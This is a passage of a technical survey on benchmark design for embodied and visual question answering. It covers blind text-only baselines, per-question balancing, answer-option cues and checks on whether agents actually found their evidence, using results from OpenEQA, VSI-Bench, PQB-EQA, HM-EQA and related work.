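Brown and colleagues measure how much a model can learn from a benchmark's text alone. They divide the test questions into five groups, train a text-only model on the questions and answers of four groups, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until every question has been scored by a model that did not train on it. VSI-Bench has 5,130 questions about spatial matters such as the sizes of rooms and the directions of objects in videos. On this benchmark, Qwen2, a small language model with seven billion parameters, scored 24.7% with prompting alone and 42.7% after this training. The procedure took 36 minutes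 on one graphics processor.

Testing only the untrained model without images would have missed the problem, because it scored about the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5%) as on MMStar (24.2%), whose designers picked questions that need an image. Training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar. VSI-Bench contains patterns that a model cannot know until it has seen some answers, such as "2" being the answer to over half of the counting questions.

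These patterns also affect models that are given images. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video, a model that answers questions about videos, on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's templates from other scenes. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the gain probably does not reflect better spatial reasoning. The blind test should therefore be run again after a model is trained on data from a benchmark's own generator.

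### Vision gain and the share of the gap

A vision gain of ten points means more when only 20 points were left to win than when 60 were, so it helps to divide the gain by the distance between the blind model and people:

share of gap closed = (score with images − blind score) / (human score − blind score)

The share of the gap between blind and human scores that a model closes by using images is 0 if images add nothing and 1 if the model does as well as people. For OpenEQA's active setting, Majumdar and colleagues list 35.5% for blind GPT-4, 41.8% for GPT-4V and 85.1% for people. GPT-4V's 6.3-point gain over blind GPT-4 closes about 13% of the 49.6-point gap between blind GPT-4 and people.

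The same calculation for their other agents gives:

| Input | Episodic-memory setting | Share of gap | Active setting | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, question only | 33.5% | 0% | 35.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with a list of objects and positions | 38.9% | 10% | 34.2% | −3% |
| GPT-4 with captions | 43.6% | 19% | 38.1% | 5% |
| GPT-4V with images | 49.6% | 30% | 41.8% | 13% |
| People | 86.8% | 100% | 85.1% | 100% |

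Every agent closed less of the gap when it had to explore on its own, and the agent that used the list of objects did slightly worse than blind GPT-4. This was partly because exploring produced a long record, much of it irrelevant to the question.

The 13% is rough because GPT-4V answered only a subset of the active questions. Given the standard errors of the two scores, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 13 points, or from none to about a quarter of the gap. The comparison also doesn't strictly keep the model fixed, since GPT-4 and GPT-4V are different models. *Beyond the Destination* (2025) tested another agent, Fine-EQA, on the full set and reports a score of 43.3%. That closes 16% of the gap, starting from GPT-4's blind score, so the low share is not only due to an unlucky sample.

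OpenEQA also raises the gain over the blind model by replacing refusals with that model's guesses. Agents built on GPT-4 and text descriptions declined to answer up to 55% of the time, and without the substitute guesses, GPT-4 with captions would have scored four points below the blind model in the episodic-memory setting. The substitution is defensible because a blind model that always guesses would otherwise beat a model that has scene information but often declines to answer. Still, a table should give scores with and without the substitution.

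The share of the gap to human scores that images close can reverse a judgement based on the gain in points. Over all the episodic-memory questions, GPT-4V gained about 11 points from images on both functional reasoning and spatial understanding. But GPT-4 without images scores much closer to people on functional reasoning, so GPT-4V closed 39% of the gap there and only 20% on spatial understanding.

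The choice of blind baseline matters less for strong agents. R4 scores 74.0% in the active setting, which closes 78% of the gap between blind and human scores if its language model guesses as well as GPT-4. The share is 80% if that model guesses much worse, at 29%, and 72% if it guesses much better, at 45%. R4 must therefore get most of its lead over a guesser from its observations, whatever its exact blind score.

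### Blind scores of current models

On recent benchmarks, a model's score without images depends far more on how the designers wrote the questions than on the extra knowledge that newer models can use to guess.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests understanding of things that pictures and video clips imply but don't show, such as whether a car would fit between two others. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images or video and 6.6% without them. People scored 93.1%, so access to the images or video closed 54% of the gap between the model's blind score and the human score. The model answered only 4 of the 522 questions correctly in all three blind attempts, and most of its lucky answers were on questions with two possible outcomes. The questions require written answers, and a judge model checks each one against a list of mandatory points, so a vague guess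 gets no credit.

On the four-choice questions of *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 21% and 24% without vision, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models correctly answered 40% to 69% of one set of questions with the image and 5% to 9% without it.

Models can also answer many questions in other recent tests without the images. The models in *HumanVQA* scored 49% to 60% without the image and 57% to 94% with it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) removed the images from 13 tasks. Scores on some tasks fell by as much as 60 points, while scores on three hardly changed. Gemma 4 scored 100% without an image on a multiple-choice version of a volume task with a fixed layout.

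Among embodied benchmarks, Garg and colleagues' blind score comes from a model with only four billion parameters, and EmbodiedBench's comes from GPT-4o. Much larger models have appeared since, so old blind scores don't show how well newer models can guess. The prompt also needs care, since *MIRAGE* (2026) found that merely naming the dataset raised blind accuracy significantly, probably because the models had been trained on the dataset's questions.

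### Three replies to the blind test

Some researchers object that a blind model has not done the task. In *Revisiting EmbodiedQA*, Wu, Jiang and Yang (2019) point out that the word-averaging model never goes anywhere, and they propose scoring an agent on both its answers and its progress towards the target. When started 50 actions (about 11 metres) from the target, their agent ended 2.36 metres nearer to it, while the blind baseline ended 0.44 metres farther away, as an agent moving at random would.

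This is a good argument for reporting two scores, but the agent still answered fewer questions correctly than the blind model, which stayed put. From that distance, the agent got 47.3% right, three points below the blind model. After practising in each test house by finding a few marker objects, it got another metre closer and reached 48.8%, which was still lower. Better navigation improved the answers, but not enough to make up for the agent's weaker use of the question.

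A second defence is that prior knowledge is part of intelligence. Majumdar and colleagues take the strong blind scores on OpenEQA as a sign that the world is regular, and knowing where people keep things does help an agent to search. But a blind model does not search, so it scores only when prior knowledge replaces observation. Ilinykh and colleagues give the example of sofas, which are often brown. A model that always answers "brown" does well on average but is wrong about a red sofa.

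The defence is even weaker when the regularity comes from the benchmark rather than the world, a distinction Brown and colleagues draw. A model can estimate a refrigerator's height from general knowledge of appliances, but nothing outside VSI-Bench makes "2" the likely answer to a counting question. EQA's grey bathtubs are also a regularity of the benchmark, since they reflect the houses that people happened to design in one online tool. Designers can let a model use its prior knowledge when it searches and still choose questions it can't answer from that knowledge alone.

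The third reply is that a high blind score shows that many of a benchmark's questions can be answered without images, but does not prove that a model given images ignores them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on a language task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They took examples that a model could get right from one sentence alone and edited the rest of the text so that the correct answer changed. Models given the full text mostly changed their answers to match. A broader follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that some models do rely on part of the input alone, depending on the task and the data.

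In embodied question answering too, a model may be using its images even when a model without any does nearly as well. Ilinykh and colleagues' model was in this position, and it lost 11 points when it received images of the wrong place. Similar overall scores can also hide large differences on particular types of question. Garg and colleagues' agent scored almost the same overall with its own images as the blind model did, but the images lowered its score from 57.5% to 40.7% on questions about whether an object had been on the route and raised it from 36.3% to 61.8% on questions about whether an object had gone out of view. The agent had barely moved, so its images probably showed few of the objects and made "no" and "gone" look like the right answers.

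According to *MIRAGE*, models that receive no image often describe one anyway, and these descriptions are indistinguishable from those based on a real image, so a model's explanation cannot establish whether it used the image. Comparing its answers with and without the image on each question is more informative. *HumanVQA* repeats its analysis on only the questions that a model gets wrong without the image (317 to 498 per model), where a correct answer is much less likely to come from the language prior.

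## Writing questions that cannot be guessed

Designers can use a blind run to find guessable questions once they are written. They can also limit guessing in advance by pairing each question with scenes where the answer differs.

### Dogs but no cats

Datasets usually guard against guessing by balancing answers overall, for example with equal numbers of "yes" and "no". This defeats an agent that always answers "yes", but not one that guesses from the question. *Grounded, or a Good Guesser?* (Shelton, Wingerd and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example in which every environment in a dataset contains dogs and none contains cats. If 100 questions ask whether there are dogs and 100 ask whether there are cats, exactly half of the answers are "yes". A model that has learned to answer "yes" for dogs and "no" for cats still gets all 200 right without looking.

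Balancing the answers also did not prevent guessing in SQA3D, a set of questions about scanned rooms that also describe where the viewer stands. In *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) took LEO, a model that takes 3D scans as input, and trained a version of it on the text alone. LEO answered 52.2% of the questions correctly with the scans, and the text-only version answered 50.6%. One guessable question they cite is "What is the black rectangular object on the wall?" Indoors, the answer is almost always "TV", and changing the mix of answers to other questions doesn't make it harder to guess.

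### One question, two scenes

Per-question balancing pairs each question with at least two scenes where the correct answer differs. A rule that uses only the question gives the same answer in every scene, so it is right in at most one of any two scenes with different correct answers. Its accuracy on a dataset made of such pairs is therefore at most 50%.

Random guessing doesn't help a model that ignores the scene. Suppose the answer to a question is *a* in one scene and *b* in another. If the model answers *a* with probability p and *b* with probability r, it gets p + r of the two right on average, and p + r cannot exceed 1. With k scenes and k different answers, its expected accuracy is at most 1/k.

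The limit will not weaken as models learn more about houses. It also applies if models use anything else that is identical in both scenes, such as a list of answer options in a fixed order. It does not apply if they use information that varies with the scene. In the benchmark by Garg and colleagues, for example, the number of supplied images matches the number of rooms visited in 69 of 116 questions. Pairing the questions would not remove this shortcut, because the image count changes along with the answer.

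Researchers first used such pairs for questions about pictures. For *Yin and Yang* (2015), people were given a clip-art scene and a yes/no question, and edited the scene to change the answer. Photographs are hard to edit, so *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) used similar photographs with different answers to the same question.

Among embodied benchmarks, IQUAD came closest to preventing guessing, because Gordon and colleagues rearranged the kitchen for each question. But Shelton and colleagues found that only 5 of its 128 questions were equally likely to be true or false. The question-only results suggest that this imbalance was hard to exploit.

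### PQB-EQA, a balanced set in Minecraft

Shelton and colleagues built PQB-EQA, which they describe as the first embodied question answering dataset with per-question balancing. It has 212 questions, each paired with two environments, which makes 424 combinations of question, environment and answer. The environments are small sections of Minecraft worlds, such as towns, caves and deserts.

The questions come from conversations between paid players, one of whom could see the world while the other could only ask about it. In one game, the questioner had to find out whether a secret task was possible, such as dyeing a sheep orange, and lost points for being the first to say words like "sheep" or "orange". The researchers kept the questions that made sense on their own and depended on the environment, and reworded some others. A program could match simple questions to environments by reading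 the game's save files. For harder questions, such as whether all the rooms are the same, people looked for two suitable environments. The correct answers for the two environments became the question's two options.

| Questions | GPT-4o, no images | GPT-4o with screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 50.9% | 79.6% |
| Other | 50.5% | 86.1% |
| All | 50.7% | 82.7% |

The blind score is 215 of 424, three more than half. Chance could easily produce that difference in a model whose answers vary slightly from run to run.

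The screenshots came from people who had walked through the environments to answer the same questions. GPT-4o's score of 82.7% therefore shows that it can use good views that someone else has found. Shelton and colleagues did not test an agent that explores on its own.

This also affects their comparison with OpenEQA. They set their 32-point gain from vision against a gain of 6.3 points in OpenEQA's active setting. (Their text swaps the two OpenEQA scores, but the difference is correct.) In the active setting, GPT-4V's views came from untargeted exploration. It gained 16 to 22 points with recorded tours, so better views probably explain part of the contrast.

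The number of screenshots may also be a clue. One pair of environments shares the question of whether there are cobwebs on the houses to the southwest. The player in the first environment spots some almost at once, while the player in the second searches a house before answering "no". If this pattern is common, a long series of screenshots makes "no" the more likely answer. Replacing the screenshots with the same number of blank images would show whether the model uses this clue.

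People took 278.8 actions per answer on average. The log counts a continuing action again every twentieth of a second, so this equals holding down one key for about 14 seconds. Fewer than a quarter of the recordings had under 50 actions, and only three had none. Most questions therefore require movement, though not hundreds of separate decisions.

PQB-EQA is also limited to multiple-choice questions in English, its graphics are not photorealistic, and it is too small to train on. Pairing ensures that a model must look, but not that it must reason about space. Of ten randomly chosen sample questions in the paper, most ask whether something is present or how many there are, as in "do you have redstone?"

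### What the answer options give away

The options-only control is a quick check on how the wrong options were written. Garg and colleagues' questions have two to four options, so anyone repeating their check should calculate the chance level separately for each question type.

In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) ran several such checks on six video question-answering benchmarks. A simple rule that uses no AI model and only compares the wording of the question and the options scored 3 to 10 points above chance. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 6 to 28 points above chance without the video. Shuffling the options changed its scores by at most 1.3 points, so the cues were in the content of the options, not their position.

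Answer options also raise the scores of models that are given the video. On EgoSchema, one of the six benchmarks, Gemini scored 80.6% with options, but when it had to answer in its own words, one judge model scored it at 22.6% and another at 30.2%. The gap is smaller in *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of spatial questions about video, where scores on the same 200 questions were 55.5% with options and 45.0% without. Some of that difference comes from strict grading, since a fifth of the free-form answers were partly correct.

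An agent that knows the answer options while it explores could search only for evidence that distinguishes between them. Piercy and colleagues therefore gave agents only the question while they searched a video, and revealed the options at the last step. In all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, the score was within 3.4 points of the usual multiple-choice score. In these tests, the options mainly helped the agents choose an answer, not find evidence. An embodied benchmark could withhold its options in the same way, but it would still need balanced questions, because agents could guess from the options once they saw them.

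Free-form questions need balancing too. In the blind run by Guo and colleagues, one of the free-form questions that GPT-6 Astra got right by luck was whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director. Without a picture, the model answered "No" and explained that the director was too far away.

### Training on the test questions

In the cross-validation audit by Brown and colleagues, a text-only model trains on some groups of a benchmark's questions and answers the others. The audit also scores each question, which shows designers which ones can be guessed from the text alone.

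A second version of the audit uses a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It trains in seconds and shows which cues it relies on. On VSI-Bench's questions about object size, it relied almost entirely on the average size of that type of object. The dishwashers in the benchmark average 90 centimetres with a standard deviation of only 3, so their size can be guessed without looking. Ceiling lights are much better test items because their sizes vary more, with an average of 72 centimetres and a standard deviation of 56. In CV-Bench, another benchmark, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them, while bookcases are the closer object in none of their 42.

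A benchmark can also pass the audit even when models answer many of its questions blind. On MMMU, a set of exam-style questions with images, GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, but training on the other test questions did not raise the text-only model's score. Models answer these questions blind by using general knowledge, which a designer can't remove by evening out the answers.

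The audit must keep both questions in a pair in the same group, either training or test. If a pair with two answer options is split, the correct answer to the test question is always the option that was wrong in training, so a text-only model could learn to pick it and score far above 50%. A benchmark that publishes some of its answers and keeps the rest secret must also avoid splitting pairs between the two sets.

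### Removing the guessable questions

Brown and colleagues also made a debiased version of VSI-Bench. They wrote rules for each question type and removed the 2,768 most predictable of the 5,130 questions. The table shows the effect on four of the seven models they tested.

| Model | Original: with video | Original: blind | Original: vision gain | Debiased: with video | Debiased: blind | Debiased: vision gain |
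|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian-S | 66.1 | 46.9 | 19.2 | 58.3 | 32.3 | 26.0 |
| LLaVA-Video, trained on similar questions | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| InternVL3-9B | 43.6 | 32.5 | 11.1 | 41.5 | 28.2 | 13.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 35.9 | 27.0 | 9.0 | 29.6 | 21.2 | 8.5 |

Removing the same number of questions at random left the vision gain of the first two models almost unchanged, so the choice of questions mattered. Removing the selected questions increased the gain most for these two models, which also had the highest blind scores, and barely changed it for most of the others. The blind scores remain well above zero. The researchers did not repeat the audit on the smaller set, so that set may contain new patterns.

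The rules removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and 68.9% of the hard ones, but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Relative-direction questions place the viewer beside one object, facing another, and are among the most useful for testing perspective-taking. The debiased version has only 54 medium and 116 hard questions left for that purpose, and its overall score is not comparable with the original's.

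Ma and colleagues filtered SQA3D by dropping every question that any of three models answered correctly both with and without 3D input, and then those that GPT-4o mini could answer from the text. LEO's score fell from 52.2% to 19.1%. Much of that fall was automatic, since LEO was one of the three models and the filter removed questions it had answered correctly. GPT4Scene was not used in the filtering, so its fall from 63.3% to 36.9% is better evidence that the easy questions had inflated scores.

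### ERQA-Plus and the reasoning a question needs

A question that nobody can guess may still test the wrong skill. In *ERQA-Plus*, Yang and Fernando (2026) try to avoid this by choosing the type of reasoning before writing the question. Their benchmark has 1,766 multiple-choice questions about 711 images, mostly from robots' cameras. Each question has one of 12 labels, such as spatial reasoning, temporal reasoning (the order of events) or path planning.

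GPT-4o wrote the questions from a list of these types, with instructions to keep visual cues out of the wording and make the wrong options plausible. Gemini 3 Pro then scored each question from 0 to 10, and GPT-4o revised the weak ones, sometimes over several rounds.

The table shows the best model overall and the best model built for robots.

| Type of question | Qwen3-VL-32B | RoboBrain2.5-8B |
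|---|---|---|
| Object reasoning | 84.9% | 89.4% |
| Spatial reasoning | 80.7% | 76.8% |
| Layout understanding | 82.1% | 77.6% |
| Path planning | 60.0% | 86.7% |
| Temporal reasoning | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| All 12 types | 83.4% | 80.8% |

Both models score slightly lower on spatial reasoning than they do overall, and the gap is larger for weaker models. The differences look much larger for the bottom two types, and Yang and Fernando call RoboBrain's lead there their most significant finding. But each of these types almost certainly has only 15 questions, because all the scores for them are multiples of one-fifteenth. If so, RoboBrain's lead on temporal reasoning is 11 correct answers to seven.

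The labels also depend on the models that wrote and checked the questions. On 300 questions, Gemini's quality scores had a correlation of only 0.42 with human scores. In one example, the original question, "Which block is farthest from the robot arm?", had a wrong answer. The revised question, "Which block is closest to the bottom-left corner of the platform?", scored 10 out of 10 and kept the label "spatial reasoning", but it no longer requires judging distance from the robot.

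The paper reports no blind baseline, so the instructions against guessable wording remain untested. One of its top-rated questions is about the likely purpose of a smaller faucet on the left. The answer is filtered water, which a blind model might well guess.

Other questions are hard to answer by habit. In one, the picture shows a robot facing the camera, and the model must pick the object closest to the robot's left side. The answer is the cup on the right of the picture, but Qwen3-VL-32B, RoboBrain and a smaller Qwen model all chose the can on the left.

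### What balancing costs

If a question has a usual answer, a balanced benchmark must also include a scene where that answer is wrong. For "What room is the fridge in?", this requires houses with the fridge outside the kitchen. *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (2026) uses 300 pairs of images, in which one image matches common sense and the other contradicts it. Designers can create unusual scenes in a simulator or a game, but not easily in a scan of a real building. Scores on balanced scenes do not predict how often an agent would be right in ordinary homes, where its expectations usually help.

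Balancing also removes natural questions. *Making the V in VQA Matter* gives the example of "what is the woman doing?", which has no partner if none of the similar photographs contains a woman. *Yin and Yang* used clip-art scenes that could be edited, but about a fifth of its balanced test set still had no partner. Balancing can also change the kind of question asked. In PQB-EQA, a player's question about the number of cacti became a choice between 17 and 18.

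Shelton and colleagues say they needed multiple choice to guarantee the balance, so the dataset cannot test how well a model writes its own answers. But the proof needs only a rule that no single answer counts as correct in both scenes. A judge that marks free-form answers right or wrong can follow this rule. OpenEQA's five-point scale may not, because a vague answer that gets a 4 in both scenes scores 75%, above the 50% limit.

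Questions about direction are easier to pair because they need no unusual scene. Ma and colleagues keep the room and the viewer's position but turn the viewer by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, so the answer to "What is on my right?" changes from the whiteboard to something else. However, they describe the new heading in words, so the text differs between versions and the proof doesn't strictly apply. An embodied benchmark could avoid this by starting the agent facing a different way and asking exactly the same question.

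## Checking that the agent found its evidence

Balanced questions force a model to look, but a correct answer still doesn't show that the agent saw the evidence for it. An agent that says the kettle was in the kitchen may have walked past the kettle or never left its starting point. Testers can tell these cases apart by keeping the questions fixed and changing only the evidence the model receives.

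### Same questions, different evidence

Garg and colleagues built their benchmark to check whether an agent found the evidence for its answer. In each episode, a planner follows a reference route to a target object. A program then samples up to six images from the route, looks up which objects the simulator recorded as visible in each, and writes four multiple-choice questions. It stores each question with the images that are supposed to support the answer. The 200 test episodes fall into four equal groups by route length, with group averages from about 7 to 23 metres.

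The same 800 questions then go to the same small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. Random guessing would score 33.0%.

| Condition | What the model receives | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | the answer options | 39.0% |
| Blind | the question, the options and the name of the target's room | 45.4% |
| Own exploration | images from the agent's own walk | 45.5% |
| Replay | the question's supporting images, taken again while the simulator repeats the reference route | 57.4% |
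| Stored images | the same supporting images, straight from storage | 58.5% |

The score after exploration shows what the agent gained by moving around when compared with the blind score, and what it missed when compared with the replay score.

While exploring, the agent sees only its current view and the category of object it is looking for, and it chooses one of six actions. The questions are about the reference route, so an agent that takes a different route may never see what they refer to. Garg and colleagues include these questions in the score because a robot that took the wrong route in a real home would have to answer them too.

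### The agent that never arrived

The exploring agent reached none of its targets. It took a median of nine actions, and 172 episodes ended because the simulator flagged it as stuck. Every action it chose was in the correct format, so checking its output would not have revealed the failure.

Replay scored 11.9 points higher than exploration, but navigation does not explain the whole gap. In replay, the agent receives both the right route and images that suit each question, while the exploring agent answers from an evenly spaced sample of its own views. Testing an agent on evenly spaced images from the reference route would separate these two advantages.

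Garg and colleagues also tested an agent built on MomaGraph-R1, a model trained to describe each view as a scene graph, which is a list of objects and the relations between them. It reached no targets either. It answered a question only if it ended the episode itself, and it gave usable answers to 128 of the 800 questions. Of these, 54 were correct, which is 42.2% of those answers but 6.8% of all the questions. Listing only the 42.2% would make this agent look nearly as good as the other one.

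### Where the evidence did not help

The scores for the eight types of question show that better evidence helped with some and not with others:

| What the question is about | Questions | Blind | Own exploration | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In how many rooms an object appeared | 131 | 61.1% | 61.1% | 69.5% |
| How many objects of a kind the house contains | 120 | 33.3% | 27.5% | 30.5% |
| How many rooms the route visited | 116 | 28.4% | 32.8% | 68.1% |
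| Which objects a room contained | 113 | 57.5% | 40.7% | 71.4% |
| Whether an object went out of view | 102 | 36.3% | 61.8% | 39.6% |
| Which room an object was in | 80 | 65.0% | 46.3% | 65.4% |
| Which of two objects came into view first | 73 | 43.8% | 57.5% | 73.2% |
| How many of an object a room contained | 65 | 36.9% | 38.5% | 46.2% |

Four of the question types, 397 questions in total, are largely answerable from text. For questions about which room an object was in, even perfect navigation added almost nothing to the blind score, which the room name in the prompt may have inflated. Questions about the whole house have a different problem, because the accepted answer counts only objects in the sampled images.

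Replay did worse than the failed explorer on questions about whether an object went out of view. As supporting images, the program stored the first and last ones in which the object was visible, and left out the later one that shows it gone. In one training episode, a bed is visible in the first two images and absent from the next five. The correct answer is that it went out of view, but both stored images show a bed.

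This flaw makes the overall gap look smaller than it is. Without these 102 questions, the scores work out to about 60% for replay, 47% for the blind model and 43% for the agent's own exploration.

The room-counting questions have the opposite problem, because the number of supplied images gives away many of the answers. A rule that answers with the number of images scores 59.5%, against 39.7% for always giving the most common answer. The paper's breakdown of image counts shows that answering "2" for one or two images and "4" for three or four would do even better, getting 81 of the 116 questions right (69.8%), slightly more than the model's 68.1% with replay. This rule is tuned to the test answers, but it shows that the replay score is not evidence that the model recognised any rooms. Supplying the same number of images for every question would remove this shortcut.

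### How far the result goes

Garg and colleagues found the near-tie between exploring and guessing with one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, which they ran once per condition. A larger model might well navigate better. Two other small models scored about 55% with the stored images, so the benefit of good evidence doesn't depend on Qwen3-VL-4B.

The rule for declaring an agent stuck is also strict, ending an episode after eight consecutive steps without a change of position, even if the agent is turning on the spot. With 30-degree turns, one of the simulator's settings, an agent that stopped to look around would be cut off after 240 degrees. Some of the 172 stuck episodes may therefore have ended while the agent was still gathering views. The agent also had no record of its previous actions, which makes it easy to repeat a useless one.

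The images are simple renderings of 256 by 256 pixels, and the simulator can count an object as visible when it covers only 33 pixels. This probably lowers the replay score, since the model may not recognise objects that the answers depend on.

### Marking the answer against the last view

*Beyond the Destination* introduces EXPRESS-Bench, a benchmark whose score includes a check that the agent found its evidence. It has 2,044 questions on 777 routes through scanned homes. GPT-4o mini wrote each question from the last image of a route, and people removed questions with more than one possible answer.

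A vision-language model grades each answer twice. The correctness grade σ runs from 1 to 5, like OpenEQA's, except that the grader also sees the agent's final view. The grounding grade δ is 1 if that view shows the object in question and the answer describes it accurately, 0.5 if the view shows it but the answer is wrong about it, and 0 if the view doesn't show it. Over N questions, the score is:

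C = (1/N) × Σ (σ × δ)/5 × 100%

These are three of the paper's examples:

| Question | Agent's answer | σ | δ | σ × δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the kitchen cabinets white? | yes (correct, cabinets in view) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Is the artwork in the living room colourful? | yes (correct, artwork not in view) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Is there a lamp on the table? | yes (wrong, table in view) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

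OpenEQA would give full marks to both of the first two answers. A second version of the score, C*, sets δ to 1 for every question and so ignores grounding. An efficiency score weights C by path length, as OpenEQA's does, but measures the path in distance instead of actions.

| System | C* (no grounding) | C (with grounding) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, question only | 59.2% | not measured |
| GPT-4o mini, random images from the reference route | 58.4% | not measured |
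| Random exploration | 62.8% | 37.0% |
| Fine-EQA | 64.0% | 40.6% |
| People | 84.0% | not measured |

Fine-EQA, the paper's own agent, searches unexplored areas and then examines the rooms most relevant to the question. It beats a randomly wandering agent by only 1.2 points when scoring ignores grounding and by 3.6 points when scoring includes it. Including grounding lowers both agents' scores by more than a third.

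The C* figures look higher than OpenEQA scores partly because the formula divides the grade by 5 without first subtracting 1, so a system that got the lowest grade on every question would score 20%. On OpenEQA's scale, the blind score of 59.2% would be about 49%.

Fine-EQA stopped 6.4 metres from the target on average, and the reference routes average 6.6 metres. Its runs therefore ended, on average, about as far from the target as they began, although an agent can sometimes see an object from across a room.

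The grounding grade depends only on the final view, so an agent that saw the bathrobe, walked on and remembered it correctly can get no credit. That makes C unsuitable for testing memory. The instructions also tell the grader to give 0 when the object is missing from the image, which could penalise an agent that correctly reports that a bedroom has no mirror. Even a relevant final view does not prove that the model used it, since the model might have given the same answer without any image.

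### Deciding when it has seen enough

*Explore until Confident* (Ren, Clark and colleagues, 2024) requires the agent to decide when to stop exploring. Its benchmark, HM-EQA, has 500 multiple-choice questions, such as where the owner left a black suitcase, set in 267 scanned homes. GPT-4V wrote the questions from twelve random views of each home, and people removed questions that were too easy or mentioned objects that weren't there. The step limit is three times the square root of the floor area in square metres, which gives 60 steps for a 400-square-metre home.

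Their agent, Explore-EQA, keeps a map and asks a vision-language model which directions look promising. At each step, it also scores every answer y:

score(y) = Rel × (p(y) − 1)

Here p(y) is the probability the model assigns to answer y given the current view, and Rel, between 0 and 1, is the model's confidence that the view is enough to answer the question. The agent rules out any answer whose score falls below a threshold and stops when one answer is left.

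Suppose that the threshold is −0.4 and the agent looks first at a blank wall (Rel = 0.1) and then at a kitchen (Rel = 0.8). The numbers are invented:

| Answer | p, blank wall | Score, blank wall | p, kitchen | Score, kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | −0.01 | 0.10 | −0.72 |
| B | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.70 | −0.24 |
| C | 0.03 | −0.10 | 0.15 | −0.68 |
| D | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0.05 | −0.76 |

At the wall, the model gives A a probability of 90%, but no score falls below −0.4, so the agent keeps exploring. In the kitchen, only B remains and the agent stops. A rule based on p alone would have stopped at the wall with the wrong answer. Ren and colleagues saw this happen often, because the model gave confident answers even when the agent faced an empty wall.

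The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning unreliable confidence scores into a guarantee. Ren and colleagues ran the agent on 300 questions with known answers and recorded the correct answer's lowest score in each episode. They then set the threshold so that this lowest score would meet it in a chosen share of episodes, 1 − ε. The same share holds for new episodes if they come from the same distribution of homes and questions.

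The guarantee is an average over all episodes and covers only whether the correct answer survives, not whether the agent saw evidence for it. Its strength also depends on ε. In the trials with a real robot, ε was 0.5, so the guarantee was only that the correct answer would survive at least half the time.

In simulation, the calibrated rule answered 58% of questions correctly using 71% of the allowed steps, while a plain cut-off on Rel needed 85% of the steps to reach the same accuracy. On the real robot, both rules got four of six questions right, and the calibrated rule took fewer steps on two of them. In many of the remaining errors, the right object was in view but the model misread it. With all steps allowed, replacing the original model with GPT-4V raised the score from 58.4% to 73.9%.

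### Correct answers without evidence

HM-EQA marks only the chosen letter, so a lucky guess counts as much as a successful search. Saxena, Buchanan and colleagues (2024), in *GraphEQA*, checked by hand how often this happened. They went through 114 questions and sorted each agent's correct answers by whether it had seen the evidence:

| Agent | Correct, evidence seen | Correct, evidence not seen | Share of correct answers without evidence |
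|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-EQA | 31.6% | 16.7% | 35% |
| Explore-EQA with GPT-4o | 22.8% | 24.6% | 52% |
| GraphEQA with GPT-4o | 58.2% | 6.4% | 10% |

Explore-EQA scores almost the same with either model, but with GPT-4o more than half of its correct answers were guesses. The researchers who sorted the answers also designed GraphEQA, so the count would be more convincing if a second team sorted them without knowing which agent gave which answer.

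They also found that the benchmark marked correct answers wrong on between 4% and 7% of the questions. One question asks the color of the pillows on "the bed", and the accepted answer is purple, but the agent had found a different bed with green pillows. *Beyond the Destination* puts the share of ambiguous questions at 35.6% for HM-EQA, 62.3% for OpenEQA and 9.7% for its own EXPRESS-Bench.

Saxena and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o can answer only 6.6% of HM-EQA from the question alone. They counted an answer only if the model was more than 50% confident in it, so this is not a blind baseline in the usual sense. Many agents have to answer however unsure they are. The prompt in *EmbodiedBrain*, for example, requires the agent to choose the best-supported option when time runs out. An agent that must always answer can get 25% of four-option questions and 50% of yes/no questions right by guessing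 at random.

### Two ways to remember a building

Some agents keep an explicit scene memory, which is a record of the building that they store outside the language model and update as they move. GraphEQA mainly stores text, and 3D-Mem stores images.

GraphEQA builds a scene graph with layers for the building, its rooms, areas within rooms, and objects. A language model names each room from the objects in it. The graph also contains the frontiers, each linked to up to three nearby objects, so when the agent is looking for a kitchen, the planner can send it to the unexplored area next to the fridge. Because the graph can't show whether a sink is empty, the agent also keeps the two images most relevant to the question. The agent stops when the model reports that it is confident.

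To choose its images, 3D-Mem starts with all the detected objects as one group and looks for a single image that shows them all. If there is none, it splits the group in two by position and tries again with each part. On OpenEQA's active questions, this reduced about 40 views per episode to 11. To pick a few of these images for a question, the model first names the kinds of object that matter. *3D-Mem* argues that images keep information that a graph loses, such as whether a coffee table would fit in front of an armchair.

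On HM-EQA, GraphEQA scored 63.5% with GPT-4o, compared with 46.4% for Explore-EQA with the same model. GraphEQA scored 13.6% with the graph alone and 45.7% with images alone. The graph therefore seems most useful for finding the right place, and the images for answering once the agent is there.

### Crediting a gain to the memory

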